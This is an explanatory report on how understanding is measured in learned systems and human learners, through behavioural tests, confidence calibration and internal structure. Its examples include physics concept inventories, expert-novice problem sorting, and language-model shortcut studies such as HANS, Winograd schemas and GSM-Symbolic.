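# Measuring understanding in learned systems by performance, confidence and internal structure

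## What understanding means and what counts as evidence of it

In ordinary use, understanding something means more than having correct information about it. A person who understands how a lock works sees how its parts depend on one another and can say what would happen if one were missing. Philosophers disagree about how to make this precise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls understanding a "protean concept". The disagreement matters in practice because researchers now routinely report that an AI system does or does not understand language, physics or medicine. They base these reports on how well the system performs tasks, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, or what they find in its internal workings.

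*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the basic difficulty with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of observed distances for different times and returns the entry for the time it receives. It gets 83% of the answers right on a test. EQUATION computes *d* = 0.5*gt*², where *d* is the distance, *t* the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula leaves out air resistance, which affected the falls recorded in LOOK-UP's table, and EQUATION gets only 76% right on the same test.

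Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who accept all these facts but disagree about which program understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP because it scored higher. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because its formula captures something about the process that produced the data, which is at best implicit in a table. Dr Benchmark thinks performing well is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode thinks performance is only evidence of understanding, as a fever is evidence of an infection, and that other evidence can outweigh it. Further test scores won't settle their argument, because they disagree about what a score measures.

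### Abilities and internal models

Dr Benchmark holds a crude form of the ability-based account, the view that understanding consists in what a system can do. The account draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning lies in its use, and on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's claim that in judging a performance intelligent we are inquiring into "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents" and not into causes. Van Kerkhove (2021) defends a pure form of the account, in which attributing understanding to someone always amounts to attributing a set of relevant abilities. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) argues for a related view from the way mathematicians talk. A teacher asked to explain the statement that a student understands the concept of a group, a basic structure in algebra, will list things the student can do, such as stating the definition, recognising examples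 and applying theorems about groups. Avigad leaves to other sciences the question of how a brain or a neural network implements those abilities.

A more careful defender of the account can side with EQUATION, because an ability covers more cases than a score measures. For a time missing from the table, such as 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. Chen and colleagues point out that AI researchers already reason this way when they treat a failure to generalise as a failure to understand. But every test covers a finite sample of cases, and the ability extends beyond them. Correct predictions for objects falling in a vacuum fit the claim that EQUATION understands falling objects in general as well as they fit the narrower claim that it understands medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum.

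Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding consists in having the right internal representations or algorithms. EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP has only pairs of numbers, so on his account the two would differ in understanding even if they answered every question identically. Psychologists similarly identify a person's understanding with a mental model or an intuitive theory. In AI, the favoured candidate is a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some domain and guides behaviour in it. One proposal sorts the understanding of language models into three tiers according to their internal mechanisms.

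Model-based accounts have trouble saying which internal properties matter, and they also need those properties to guide behaviour. Chen and colleagues consider a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. Most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law. The definition of a world model therefore includes a clause about guiding behaviour, which makes model-based accounts depend partly on abilities. Ability-based accounts can also resemble model-based ones. Avigad emphasises abilities but places his proposal closer to theories of mental representation than to purely behavioural ones, because the abilities he has in mind are abilities to carry out steps of reasoning.

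Some philosophers add requirements that neither abilities nor internal models can meet on their own, such as the right causal history. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. A second Alex, similar in every relevant respect, would have left the system in the same internal state, but the system has never met her. If it understands only the first Alex, the difference lies in its past, and no test of its present behaviour or internal state could detect it. Another requirement is subjective experience, which seems most plausible where the thing understood is itself a feeling. Perhaps nobody fully understands grief, for example, without having felt something like it. Researchers have no accepted way to measure experience in a machine. The rest of this report therefore covers measures of abilities and internal models, and someone who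 insists on history or experience will regard even perfect results as incomplete.

### Whether behaviour could ever be enough

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) gives the best-known argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of writing in Chinese, a language he does not know. Rules written in English tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside regard one batch as a story, another as questions about it, and the symbols he returns as answers. With good enough rules, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program does only what he does in the room, so running a program can never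 be enough for it to understand either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces Searle's argument to two premises. The first is that if the right program were enough for understanding, anything that ran it would come to understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run it without coming to understand Chinese. In the most common reply, which critics call the systems reply, they accept that the man in the room does not understand Chinese but argue that the whole system of man, rules and records does. The man is only one component, like the processor in a computer. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

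His answer is weaker than it looks. The philosopher David Cole asks what would happen if the people outside put personal questions in Chinese, such as how tall the respondent is or what it had for breakfast. The replies would not be Searle's own, and they would not draw on his memories or beliefs. So if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle, and his ignorance of Chinese is no evidence that the understanding is absent. This does not prove that anything in the room understands, but it does show that Searle needs a further argument to conclude that nothing there understands Chinese from the fact that he does not.

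Searle's Chinese room argument rules out too much to help in choosing a measure of understanding. He claims that no purely formal procedure, however sophisticated, is sufficient for understanding. If he is right, a researcher who found in a computer exactly the algorithm that a model-based account requires would still not have found understanding. The argument therefore gives no reason to trust an internal examination over an exam score, or one exam over another.

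The philosopher Ned Block described a more useful example a year later, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was criticizing the Turing test as a test of intelligence, by which he meant the possession of thought or reason. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The number of conversations that two parties could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagined a large team of programmers recording all the ones in which one party's contributions are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its next line. After each further message from the judge, the machine picks again from the conversations that match everything typed so far. It would respond sensibly to anything the judge could type, but according to Block it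 "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He did not require that processing to resemble a human's. He thought that if we met Martians who talked, traded and made films as we do, it would be chauvinism to deny them intelligence because their brains worked on different principles. He claimed only that some kinds of processing, such as searching a giant list, are too poor to count, and he admitted that he could not say what the missing "richness" is.

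The obvious reply is that no such machine could exist. Block himself estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains a hundred, the machine would have to handle 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains that critics have used such numbers to argue that a compact program that passed the test could not be a table. To explain its success, they argue, we would have to suppose that it contained representations of abstract concepts and some capacity for learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but does not endorse the conclusion that efficiency is what separates a mind from a mindless imitation.

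Block replied that his opponents were defining intelligence, and a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed amending the definition so that sensible behaviour counts only when the system avoids an exponential search. Block answered that opponents who accept this amendment concede his point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the machine.

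Both sides seem to be right, about different questions. Block's example shows that behaviour alone can't define understanding or intelligence. But the size of the table matters a lot when we treat behaviour as evidence of them. Shieber (2006) argues that the Turing test works if we accept statistical instead of logical proof and make weak assumptions about what could physically exist, a change that he says makes no conceivable practical difference. This defence works for long, open-ended conversation, which most tests of AI systems don't involve. A few thousand fixed multiple-choice questions and their answers would fit easily in a phone's memory, so memorisation is a practical way to pass such a test. Shieber's 2015 post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* calls memorisation the best argument against behavioural tests.

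### Rival explanations

Memorisation is one rival explanation, meaning a way to get the same test result without understanding. Another of Block's examples shows how specific a rival can be. Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that they are playing each other. His moves are no evidence that he understands chess, because they would be just as good if he knew nothing about the game. If one grandmaster left, Jones's next few moves would be strong evidence of whether he understands chess.

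The general principle is that a result supports a claim of understanding only so far as the result is likelier if the system understands than if a rival explanation is true. Probability theory gives this an exact form:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result | understanding) ÷ P(result | rival explanation)

Here P(result | understanding) is the probability of getting the result if the system understands, and the odds compare understanding with that one rival. Suppose an investigator thinks a program is equally likely to contain the falling-body formula or a table. Suppose also that either kind of program would pass with probability 0.9 if she tested it only on time values that a table would contain. The ratio is then 1, and a pass leaves the odds even. If she tests it on time values that no table would contain, a program with the formula still passes with probability 0.9, but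 one with a table passes, by luck, with probability 0.03. The ratio is then 30, and a pass moves the odds to 30 to 1 in favor of the formula.

That figure compares the formula only with a plain table. Another table might be used with a rule for averaging neighbouring entries. Without air resistance, the entries for two and three seconds are 19.6 and 44.1 metres, and their average, 31.9, is within about 4% of the correct distance for two and a half seconds. An examiner who allowed a 5% error would pass it. To expose the averaging, she would have to mark more strictly or ask about a fall much longer than any in the table. Designing tests in this field is largely a matter of thinking of the next rival method and finding a case where it would fail.

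By the same rule, a wrong answer counts against understanding only if a system that understood would have been unlikely to give it. Chen and colleagues note that poor performance can hide competence that would show under other conditions, as when a student who knows the material misreads the instructions.

It also explains why a test can be good evidence for people and poor evidence for machines. Law examiners can treat a high score on the bar exam as a sign that a candidate understands the law, because people who score high usually also have relevant experience and can handle new cases. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, could score in the top 10% on the exam, as Chen and colleagues report. But it had no experience of legal practice, and its score might not reflect the ability to generalise that the exam measures in people. Training to the test makes the problem worse,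 because a system optimised for a particular measure is likely to score high whether or not it understands anything, and the ratio in the formula then falls towards 1.

### Naming the system and the target

Much confusion comes from claims that don't specify which system understands or what it understands. Chen and colleagues recommend phrasing every question about understanding as "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the target of understanding, the specific thing S is said to understand.

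"Do language models understand language?" doesn't specify which system S or which target T is meant. S might be the whole class of models, one particular trained model, or a trained model with access to the internet. It might also be a model together with a person who coaches it through a problem step by step, in which case some of the understanding could be the person's. In many commercial products, S is harder to identify because a user's question goes to one of several models and the user isn't told which. T might be the meanings of words, English syntax, or something else, and a system that succeeds with one may fail with another. Specifying T also makes the two falling-body programs less puzzling. LOOK-UP is the better source if T is how far certain objects fell on certain occasions, but if T is how gravity relates distance to time, EQUATION has some claim to understanding it and LOOK-UP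 has almost none.

### The three kinds of measure

A *behavioural measure* is a test based only on a system's outputs on tasks. School exams are behavioural measures, and so are benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare AI models. A broad enough behavioural measure comes close to measuring understanding directly on an ability-based account, but is always indirect on a model-based account.

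With a *confidence measure*, researchers check whether a system's certainty matches how often it is right. If a forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should happen. Neither account of understanding mentions confidence, and the falling-body programs show that it can vary independently of both performance and structure. EQUATION contains the law, but if it attached complete certainty to each answer, it would be badly overconfident, because it is right 76% of the time. If LOOK-UP attached a confidence of 83% to each answer, its confidence would match its record on that test exactly, but it would contain no more information about gravity than before. Well-matched confidence is evidence that a system can separate its reliable answers from its unreliable ones, which is related to understanding the target but different from it.

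A *structural measure* is a test of what a system's internal states represent or which algorithm it runs. For EQUATION, that means reading one line of code. The systems people most want to test have no such line, and studying them requires some machine learning vocabulary.

A *neural network* is a program that turns an input into an output by arithmetic with a very large set of adjustable numbers. A *language model* is a neural network whose developers have adjusted those numbers so that it predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. Developers usually then adjust the numbers further so that the model follows instructions and answers questions.

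*Training* is the process of adjustment, and *training data* are the examples developers use for it. *Held-out data* are examples they keep back for testing. Success on held-out data is evidence against the simplest kind of memorisation. However, held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data, so an incidental pattern that predicts the answer in one set may also predict it in the other. An *out-of-distribution test* uses cases that differ systematically from the training data.

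A network computes in a series of stages called *layers*, each of which works on the results of earlier ones. The numbers the layers produce for a particular input are the network's *activations*.

A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property of the input, or of the situation it describes, from a network's activations. If a neural network had learned to predict falling distances, a probe might recover the square of the time from one of its middle layers. That would show that the information was present, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers could make an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the activations. For a two-second fall, they could change the part of the activations that seems to encode the square of the time from four to nine, and see whether the network's prediction moved from about 19.6 metres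 to about 44.1.

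## How understanding is tested in human learners

All three kinds of measure began as tests of people, and many of the best-known studies used physics students. Most people believe from everyday experience that heavy things fall faster and that a moving object needs something to keep it moving. A mechanics course contradicts both beliefs, but a student can learn to do the calculations without giving up either one.

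### The Force Concept Inventory

*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) introduced a multiple-choice test designed to detect students' mistaken beliefs about force and motion. It has about thirty questions and requires almost no calculation. One question concerns a collision between a truck and a car. By Newton's third law, each exerts the same force on the other. One wrong option is that the truck exerts the greater force, which appeals to students who picture a collision as a struggle that the heavier object wins. Another is that neither exerts any force and the car gets smashed because it is in the way. The wrong options come from research into the answers students most often give, according to the University of Maryland's *Evaluating Concept Learning*. A wrong answer therefore usually points to a particular mistaken belief, and the test covers 28 of them.

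Hestenes and colleagues collected results from more than 1,500 high-school students and more than 500 university students. Random guessing among five options would score 20% on average. In regular first-year physics classes at Arizona high schools, the average was 27% before the course and 48% after it. In the standard course at Arizona State University, the average rose from 52% to 63%. Hestenes and colleagues regard 80% as the threshold for thinking in Newtonian terms, and even the regular introductory course at Harvard averaged only 77%.

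Many students who fall short of the threshold can still solve ordinary physics problems. Hestenes and colleagues warn that students with only moderate scores may do well on conventional exams and get good grades. They blame the problems teachers choose. Teachers learn to avoid qualitative questions that their students find too hard, and students do better on problems they can solve by substituting values into the right equation, which takes very little understanding of force. Hestenes and colleagues don't say how many students fit this description, but their class averages show that classes with the same Inventory score can differ in problem-solving skill. Two Arizona State courses both averaged 63% on the Inventory, but on a separate problem-solving test one averaged 61% and the other 48%.

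The Inventory can also overstate students' understanding. Swackhamer interviewed 20 students about their answers and found that those who had the relevant Newtonian concept rarely chose a wrong option, but that students fairly often chose the right option for a non-Newtonian reason. A wrong answer is therefore strong evidence against understanding, and a right answer is weaker evidence for it, by the odds formula in the previous section. For this reason, Hestenes and colleagues treat any score below about 80% as an upper limit on what the student understands. They also give little weight to single questions and look for a consistent pattern across the test, an idea that keystone sets make more precise.

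Hestenes interviewed 16 students who were starting graduate mechanics. Three did not understand Newton's third law. Only two of the 16 really understood why things float, although about a third of the others could state Archimedes' principle, the law that explains floating.

### Answers, reasons and certainty

Interviews take too long for a large class. A three-tier test collects some of the same information on paper by having students choose an answer, give a reason for it, and rate how certain they are.

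Suppose two students answer that the truck exerts the greater force and give the reason that heavier things push harder. One is certain and the other says she is guessing. An ordinary test would give them the same mark. On a three-tier test, the certain student appears to have a firm misconception, while the other probably doesn't know and picked something that sounded plausible. The reasons also reveal students like those Swackhamer found, who reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A wrong answer with a correct reason suggests a slip or a misreading.

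Teachers need to separate ignorance from misconception because the remedies differ. A student who has no view about collisions may need only an explanation. Hestenes and colleagues report that simply telling students about their misconceptions has very little effect, and that students overcome them only when they have something better to replace them with.

The certainty scale is the weak point because someone has to decide where "certain" begins. If the scale runs from one to six and four or above counts as certain, a cautious student with a settled misconception may mark three and be classified as ignorant, while a bold student who guesses wrong may mark five and be classified as having a misconception. The classification is therefore reliable only to the extent that students' stated certainty matches their actual beliefs. Calibration, the match between certainty and the frequency of being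 right, is a separate question with its own formulas.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also have a general sense of how well they understand something, even without answering questions about it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this sense in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure.

In Rozenblit and Keil's study, participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's account. After trying to explain, they rated their understanding lower. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that participants overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more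 than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker. That person wants instructions, and an explanation of short-range radio waves would not help.

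The usual interpretation of the drop in ratings is that trying to explain a zip makes people notice gaps in their knowledge of zips. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that this is at best a partial explanation. They had people rate six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. In their second experiment, the average rating fell from 3.47 to 3.11 for the explained device, but it fell just as much for the other five, from 3.47 to 3.03. Ratings also fell, from 3.56 to 3.37, among people who copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining a device. In a third experiment, which added topics such as snow and trade with China, the rating of the explained item fell by 0.21 points, compared with 0.15 among people who only copied text.

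The drop in ratings is a poor measure of how far someone had overestimated their knowledge of a particular device, because some of it comes from rating the same things twice and some seems to be a broader loss of confidence. The lower rating isn't necessarily accurate either. To check, a researcher would have to mark the explanations and compare the marks with the ratings. The broader claim that people overrate their understanding doesn't rest only on the size of this drop. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes lay explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and adds that most people overestimate them.

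### How experts and novices sort problems

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) studied how people organise their knowledge of physics. They typed 24 textbook problems on separate cards and gave them to eight advanced PhD students, whom they counted as experts, and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person sorted the cards into groups of problems with similar solutions, without using pencil and paper, and then explained the groups.

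Experts and novices sorted the problems into about the same number of groups, averaging 8.4 and 8.6, and both closely reproduced their groups when they sorted the problems again. But they grouped different problems together. All eight novices, who were undergraduates, paired two problems about rotating discs, and seven paired two about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight experts paired two problems that look quite different but that a physicist would solve using conservation of energy. The experts also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30.

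Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which they varied the objects and the relevant law separately. Two described the same situation and differed only in the question at the end. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted the problems entirely by surface features, and put two momentum problems under energy because they were worded in terms of energy. A physics professor sorted them by law and disagreed with the researchers' classification on one problem.

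The original study's eight novices were too few to represent a whole class. Mason and Singh (2016), in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, gave a similar task to 403 students. None of the original novices had made a group for energy principles or for Newton's second law, but in Mason and Singh's calculus-based course, 73% of students made a group for energy principles and 38% made one for Newton's laws. The two studies shared only seven problems, but even on those, 31% of students in a less mathematical course used energy principles. Between 27% and 55% of students in each course still made a group for friction, a surface feature.

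When people sort physics problems into groups, using an expert's label for a group is easier than putting the right problems in it. Mason and Singh (2016), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, therefore also judged the quality of the groups, and still found a large overlap between students in the calculus-based course and physics graduate students. Sorting can show that people organise problems differently, but it doesn't divide them neatly into novices and experts.

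### Knowledge networks

A method called structural assessment of knowledge gives a more detailed picture. *Specificity of Structural Assessment of Knowledge* (Trumpower, Sharara and Goldsmith, 2010) describes the usual procedure, in which a student rates how closely related the two concepts are in every possible pair from a list. A list of *n* concepts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 12 concepts need 66 ratings. A program called Pathfinder then treats the ratings as distances, with more closely related concepts nearer each other. It links two concepts directly only if no route through other concepts is shorter.

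Suppose a student's ratings put the cerebellum at a distance of 1 from the hindbrain, the hindbrain at 1 from the medulla, and the cerebellum at 4 from the medulla. If we measure a route by adding its steps, the route from the cerebellum to the medulla through the hindbrain has length 2. The program leaves out the direct link because it is longer. The remaining links form a network of the relations the student apparently considers most important.

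Researchers then compare it with a network from a teacher or, preferably, from the averaged ratings of several experts:

similarity = links in both networks ÷ links in either network

A score of 1 means that the networks are identical. Trumpower and colleagues illustrate a limitation of this score with two imaginary students of experimental design. The expert network has seven links, and each student's network has six of them and no others, so both students score 6/7, or 0.86. One student's network lacks the link between random assignment and experiments that compare different groups of people. The other lacks the link between counterbalancing (varying the order of conditions) and experiments in which everyone goes through every condition. The two students would probably make different mistakes, but their scores are the same.

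Instead of asking students to rate how closely concepts are related, teachers sometimes have them draw a concept map, with labelled lines between concepts. Drawing one takes training, and students may leave out links to keep the page tidy. Ratings avoid both problems but don't record how the concepts are related, so a student who thinks that force is proportional to velocity and one who knows how force changes velocity might both rate the two concepts as closely related.

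The main evidence for the method is that network scores predict marks. *Structural Assessment of Knowledge and Skill* (Johnson and Goldsmith, 1992) reports that, in a university course in experimental design, the correlation between network scores and course performance rose from .15 when students rated five concepts to .74 when they rated 30. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. With 24 concepts, correlations ranged from about .50 to .85 across courses in cognitive psychology, computer programming and experimental design. These results are hard to judge because Johnson and Goldsmith don't give the numbers of students. In a class of 40, an observed correlation of .74 would be compatible with a true value between about .56 and .85.

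A high correlation with exam marks is also an odd goal for a test meant to improve on exams. Johnson and Goldsmith acknowledge that they would not be happy with a perfect correlation, because they doubt the validity of conventional exams and use them only to get a new method started. *Use of Structural Assessment of Knowledge for Outcomes Assessment* (Stevenson, Shah and Bish, 2016) cites more useful evidence from work in which similarity to an expert's network correlated more strongly with essays and complex problem solving than with multiple-choice answers.

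Trumpower and colleagues tested whether particular links between concepts predict particular abilities. They gave 35 undergraduates with no programming experience 15 minutes to study a simple programming language, then had them rate its 12 concepts and solve problems. Twelve students had both of the links that experts drew between the commands controlling the order of steps. These students did better on problems about that order, with an average rank of 22.4 against 15.7 for the rest, where a higher rank means more correct answers. On other problems, the two groups' average ranks were almost equal, at 18.3 and 17.9. Results for a different set of links were less clear. The eight students who had them did better on the matching problems, but also somewhat better on the others, and the group was very small.

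Stevenson and colleagues followed 63 students in three courses that covered both brain anatomy and the physiology of nerve cells. After teaching, the students' networks for anatomy were closer to an expert's. In the introductory neuroscience course, for example, average similarity rose from 0.245 to 0.313. Across the three courses, their networks for physiology hardly changed. Perhaps the students learned little physiology, but the method may also suit anatomy better. Anatomy is a hierarchy of parts, which a network represents well, whereas physiology is largely a sequence of events, and ratings of relatedness don't record their order. Stevenson and colleagues did not compare the networks with course marks, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

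Sorting and rating tasks infer internal structure from behaviour. Brain imaging is more direct. In *Neural alignment predicts learning outcomes in students*, researchers recorded brain activity while computer science students answered exam questions, and measured how similar the activity for each question was to the typical activity for other questions. The closer a student's pattern of similarities was to that of experts or of the class, the better the student tended to do on the question. This too is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the pattern caused the better answers.

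### Why these inferences are reasonable for people

A few dozen multiple-choice questions can reveal what students believe about force because students' mistaken beliefs are limited in number and researchers already know most of them. Swackhamer was amazed at how predictably his interviewees repeated the results of earlier interviews. Hestenes and colleagues call the misconceptions universal and advise teachers they need not repeat the interviews with every class. If students held hundreds of unrelated ideas, five answer options could not represent them all, and some of those ideas might lead to right answers in ways no test designer had considered.

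Even in the Force Concept Inventory, students could answer one question correctly without understanding the physics. The question was supposed to test whether they could combine two forces, but most of them got it right, including many who did badly on the rest of the test. Hestenes and colleagues realised that a student who believed that only the stronger force affects the motion would choose the same option.

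They could recognise the fault because they had other evidence about what students believed. Researchers have checked the Inventory extensively, and PhysPort's *Force Concept Inventory (FCI)*, a guide for physics teachers, gives it the highest rating for research validation. Knowledge networks have less support, but researchers have compared them with exams, essays and problem solving. Such checks apply to the kinds of people tested, and the difference between the sorting studies of eight volunteers and of 403 students shows how much the choice of people can matter.

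These tests also depend on students reasoning their way to the answers. Hestenes and colleagues note that students can memorise the Inventory's answers, and that if a teacher supplies them, students skip the reasoning the questions were meant to prompt.

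## What a high task score shows, and how altered tasks test it

OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, correctly answers 90.4% of 602 test questions in *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems. Like GPT-4's bar exam result, this score is weaker evidence of understanding than the same score from a student would be.

### From a score to an expectation

The score directly supports only a prediction about more questions of the same kind. If the 602 questions are like a random sample from a large supply, and none of them was in Astra's training data, Astra should get about 90% of further questions from that supply right. The standard error is √(0.904 × 0.096 ÷ 602), or about 1.2 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 88% and 93%. This calculation doesn't depend on how Astra finds its answers, so it would be the same for a table or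 a formula.

The prediction also applies only to the same mix of questions. Astra got 94.1% right in atomic physics but 80.4% in optics, so someone with a set of optics problems should expect more errors than the overall score suggests. The calculation gives no prediction for kinds of problems that the supply doesn't contain.

If test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, researchers call the test contaminated. This can happen unintentionally, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where popular benchmarks are posted. *Physics* had been public for well over a year when OpenAI released Astra, so contamination may have inflated Astra's score, but the score alone isn't enough to tell.

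### Right answers from the wrong rule

Even an uncontaminated test can reward a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the test data for reasons unrelated to the target. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher, exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. He could answer strangers as well as his owner, so deliberate fraud was unlikely. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, Hans went from about nine right answers in ten to fewer than one in ten. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that people unknowingly leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up a little when the count reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when they did.

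Thousands more questions of the usual sort would not have shown that the horse relied on a cue, because every questioner who knew the answer supplied one. The same problem affects held-out data. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that the models answered yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. In a standard training set, examples that fitted this shortcut outnumbered those that contradicted it by about eight to one. Held-out questions from the same source had a similar imbalance, so a model could use the shortcut and still score well.

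McCoy and colleagues therefore wrote a test called HANS, with many pairs for which the shortcut fails. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", though every word of the second sentence appears in the first. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 84% on ordinary held-out questions. On HANS, it was almost always right where the shortcut gave the right answer, but right less than 20% of the time where it didn't. Guessing would have scored 50%, so a score far below that is a sign that BERT was following a wrong rule rather than guessing.

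In a 2020 follow-up, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT on the same examples, varying only random details such as the order of the examples. On ordinary held-out questions, all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS sentences that swapped subject and object, they scored from 0% to 66%. The ordinary test could not distinguish copies that had learned quite different rules. Later models that had learned from much more text, such as RoBERTa, did considerably better on HANS after the same training, so the failure was not inherent to this kind of network.

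Hector Levesque and two other computer scientists proposed Winograd schemas in 2012 as a test that a machine could not pass by looking things up. Each schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences, such as "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full" and the same sentence ending in "empty". The reader has to say what "it" refers to, and the answer changes with the last word. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, the winner of a 2016 competition got 58% right, barely better than guessing. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 got nearly 90%, and other models later reached about 97% on one well-known set of schemas, roughly the human level.

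Many of the sentences turned out to allow shortcuts. In "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster", a model can pick the sports car merely because texts associate sports cars with speed. That association also gives the right answer when the last word is "slower", but the wrong one if the mail truck passes the sports car. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to remove such sentences from WinoGrande, a new collection of 44,000, by discarding those that a simple program could solve. The best models soon scored close to 90% on that too, compared with 94% for people.

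A follow-up study gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right, and the models then did much worse than people. Scoring by pairs is stricter because a system that always picks the same noun gets half the sentences right but none of the pairs. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) found that language models did well on standard tests of what words refer to, but often failed when the context was changed slightly. It also found that different benchmarks for this ability ranked the same models differently, so at least some of them must be measuring something besides that ability.

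### Changing the question

The philosopher James Woodward, in Chen and colleagues' summary, ties understanding to answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. An investigator can ask a model such questions by altering a task and checking whether the answer changes when it should and stays the same otherwise. But almost any alteration can also make the task harder for someone who understands it.

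In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 models on arithmetic problems with altered names and numbers. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of over 8,000 school arithmetic problems, into templates and filled in each one 50 ways, which gave 50 versions of the same 100-question test. Most models scored higher on the original questions than on a typical new version, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought that some of the original questions might have been in the training data. They also hypothesised that the models could not reason logically and were imitating steps from their training data.

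Their results fit that hypothesis less well than they first appear to. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. Mirzadeh and colleagues also stressed how much scores varied between versions, by more than 12 points for the small model Gemma2-9B. But chance alone could produce a spread that large. If a model has an 80% probability of answering each question correctly, its scores on 100-question tests will have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart.

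Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment with 20 of the models, using statistics that account for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight models changed significantly. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. Accounting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which had the model write a program so that a computer did the arithmetic. Some of the apparent failure of reasoning was therefore probably difficulty with arithmetic.

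An insignificant drop may still be real, because the original set has only 100 questions and a decline of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. The reanalysis also left out OpenAI's models and covered no newer ones. *INDUCTION* (2026) tested more recent models on logic problems that required finding a formula to define a concept. A small trial replaced every symbol in 30 problems with a nonsense word such as "Blorp". GPT-5.2 went from 20 right answers to 22, and Gemini 3 from 12 to 10. Thirty problems are too few to detect a modest effect, but a model that depended heavily on familiar symbols should have done much worse.

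Mirzadeh and colleagues found larger effects when they added a clause to each problem that sounded relevant but made no difference to the answer. In one problem, the task was to count the kiwis someone picked over three days. The added clause was that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Scores fell by up to 65%. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the effect of changing the numbers, because a kiwi's size doesn't affect the count. Still, school problems rarely include a number that the pupil doesn't need, and some children would presumably subtract the five as well. Without results from people on the same questions, it is hard to say how much of the drop reflects a lack of understanding.

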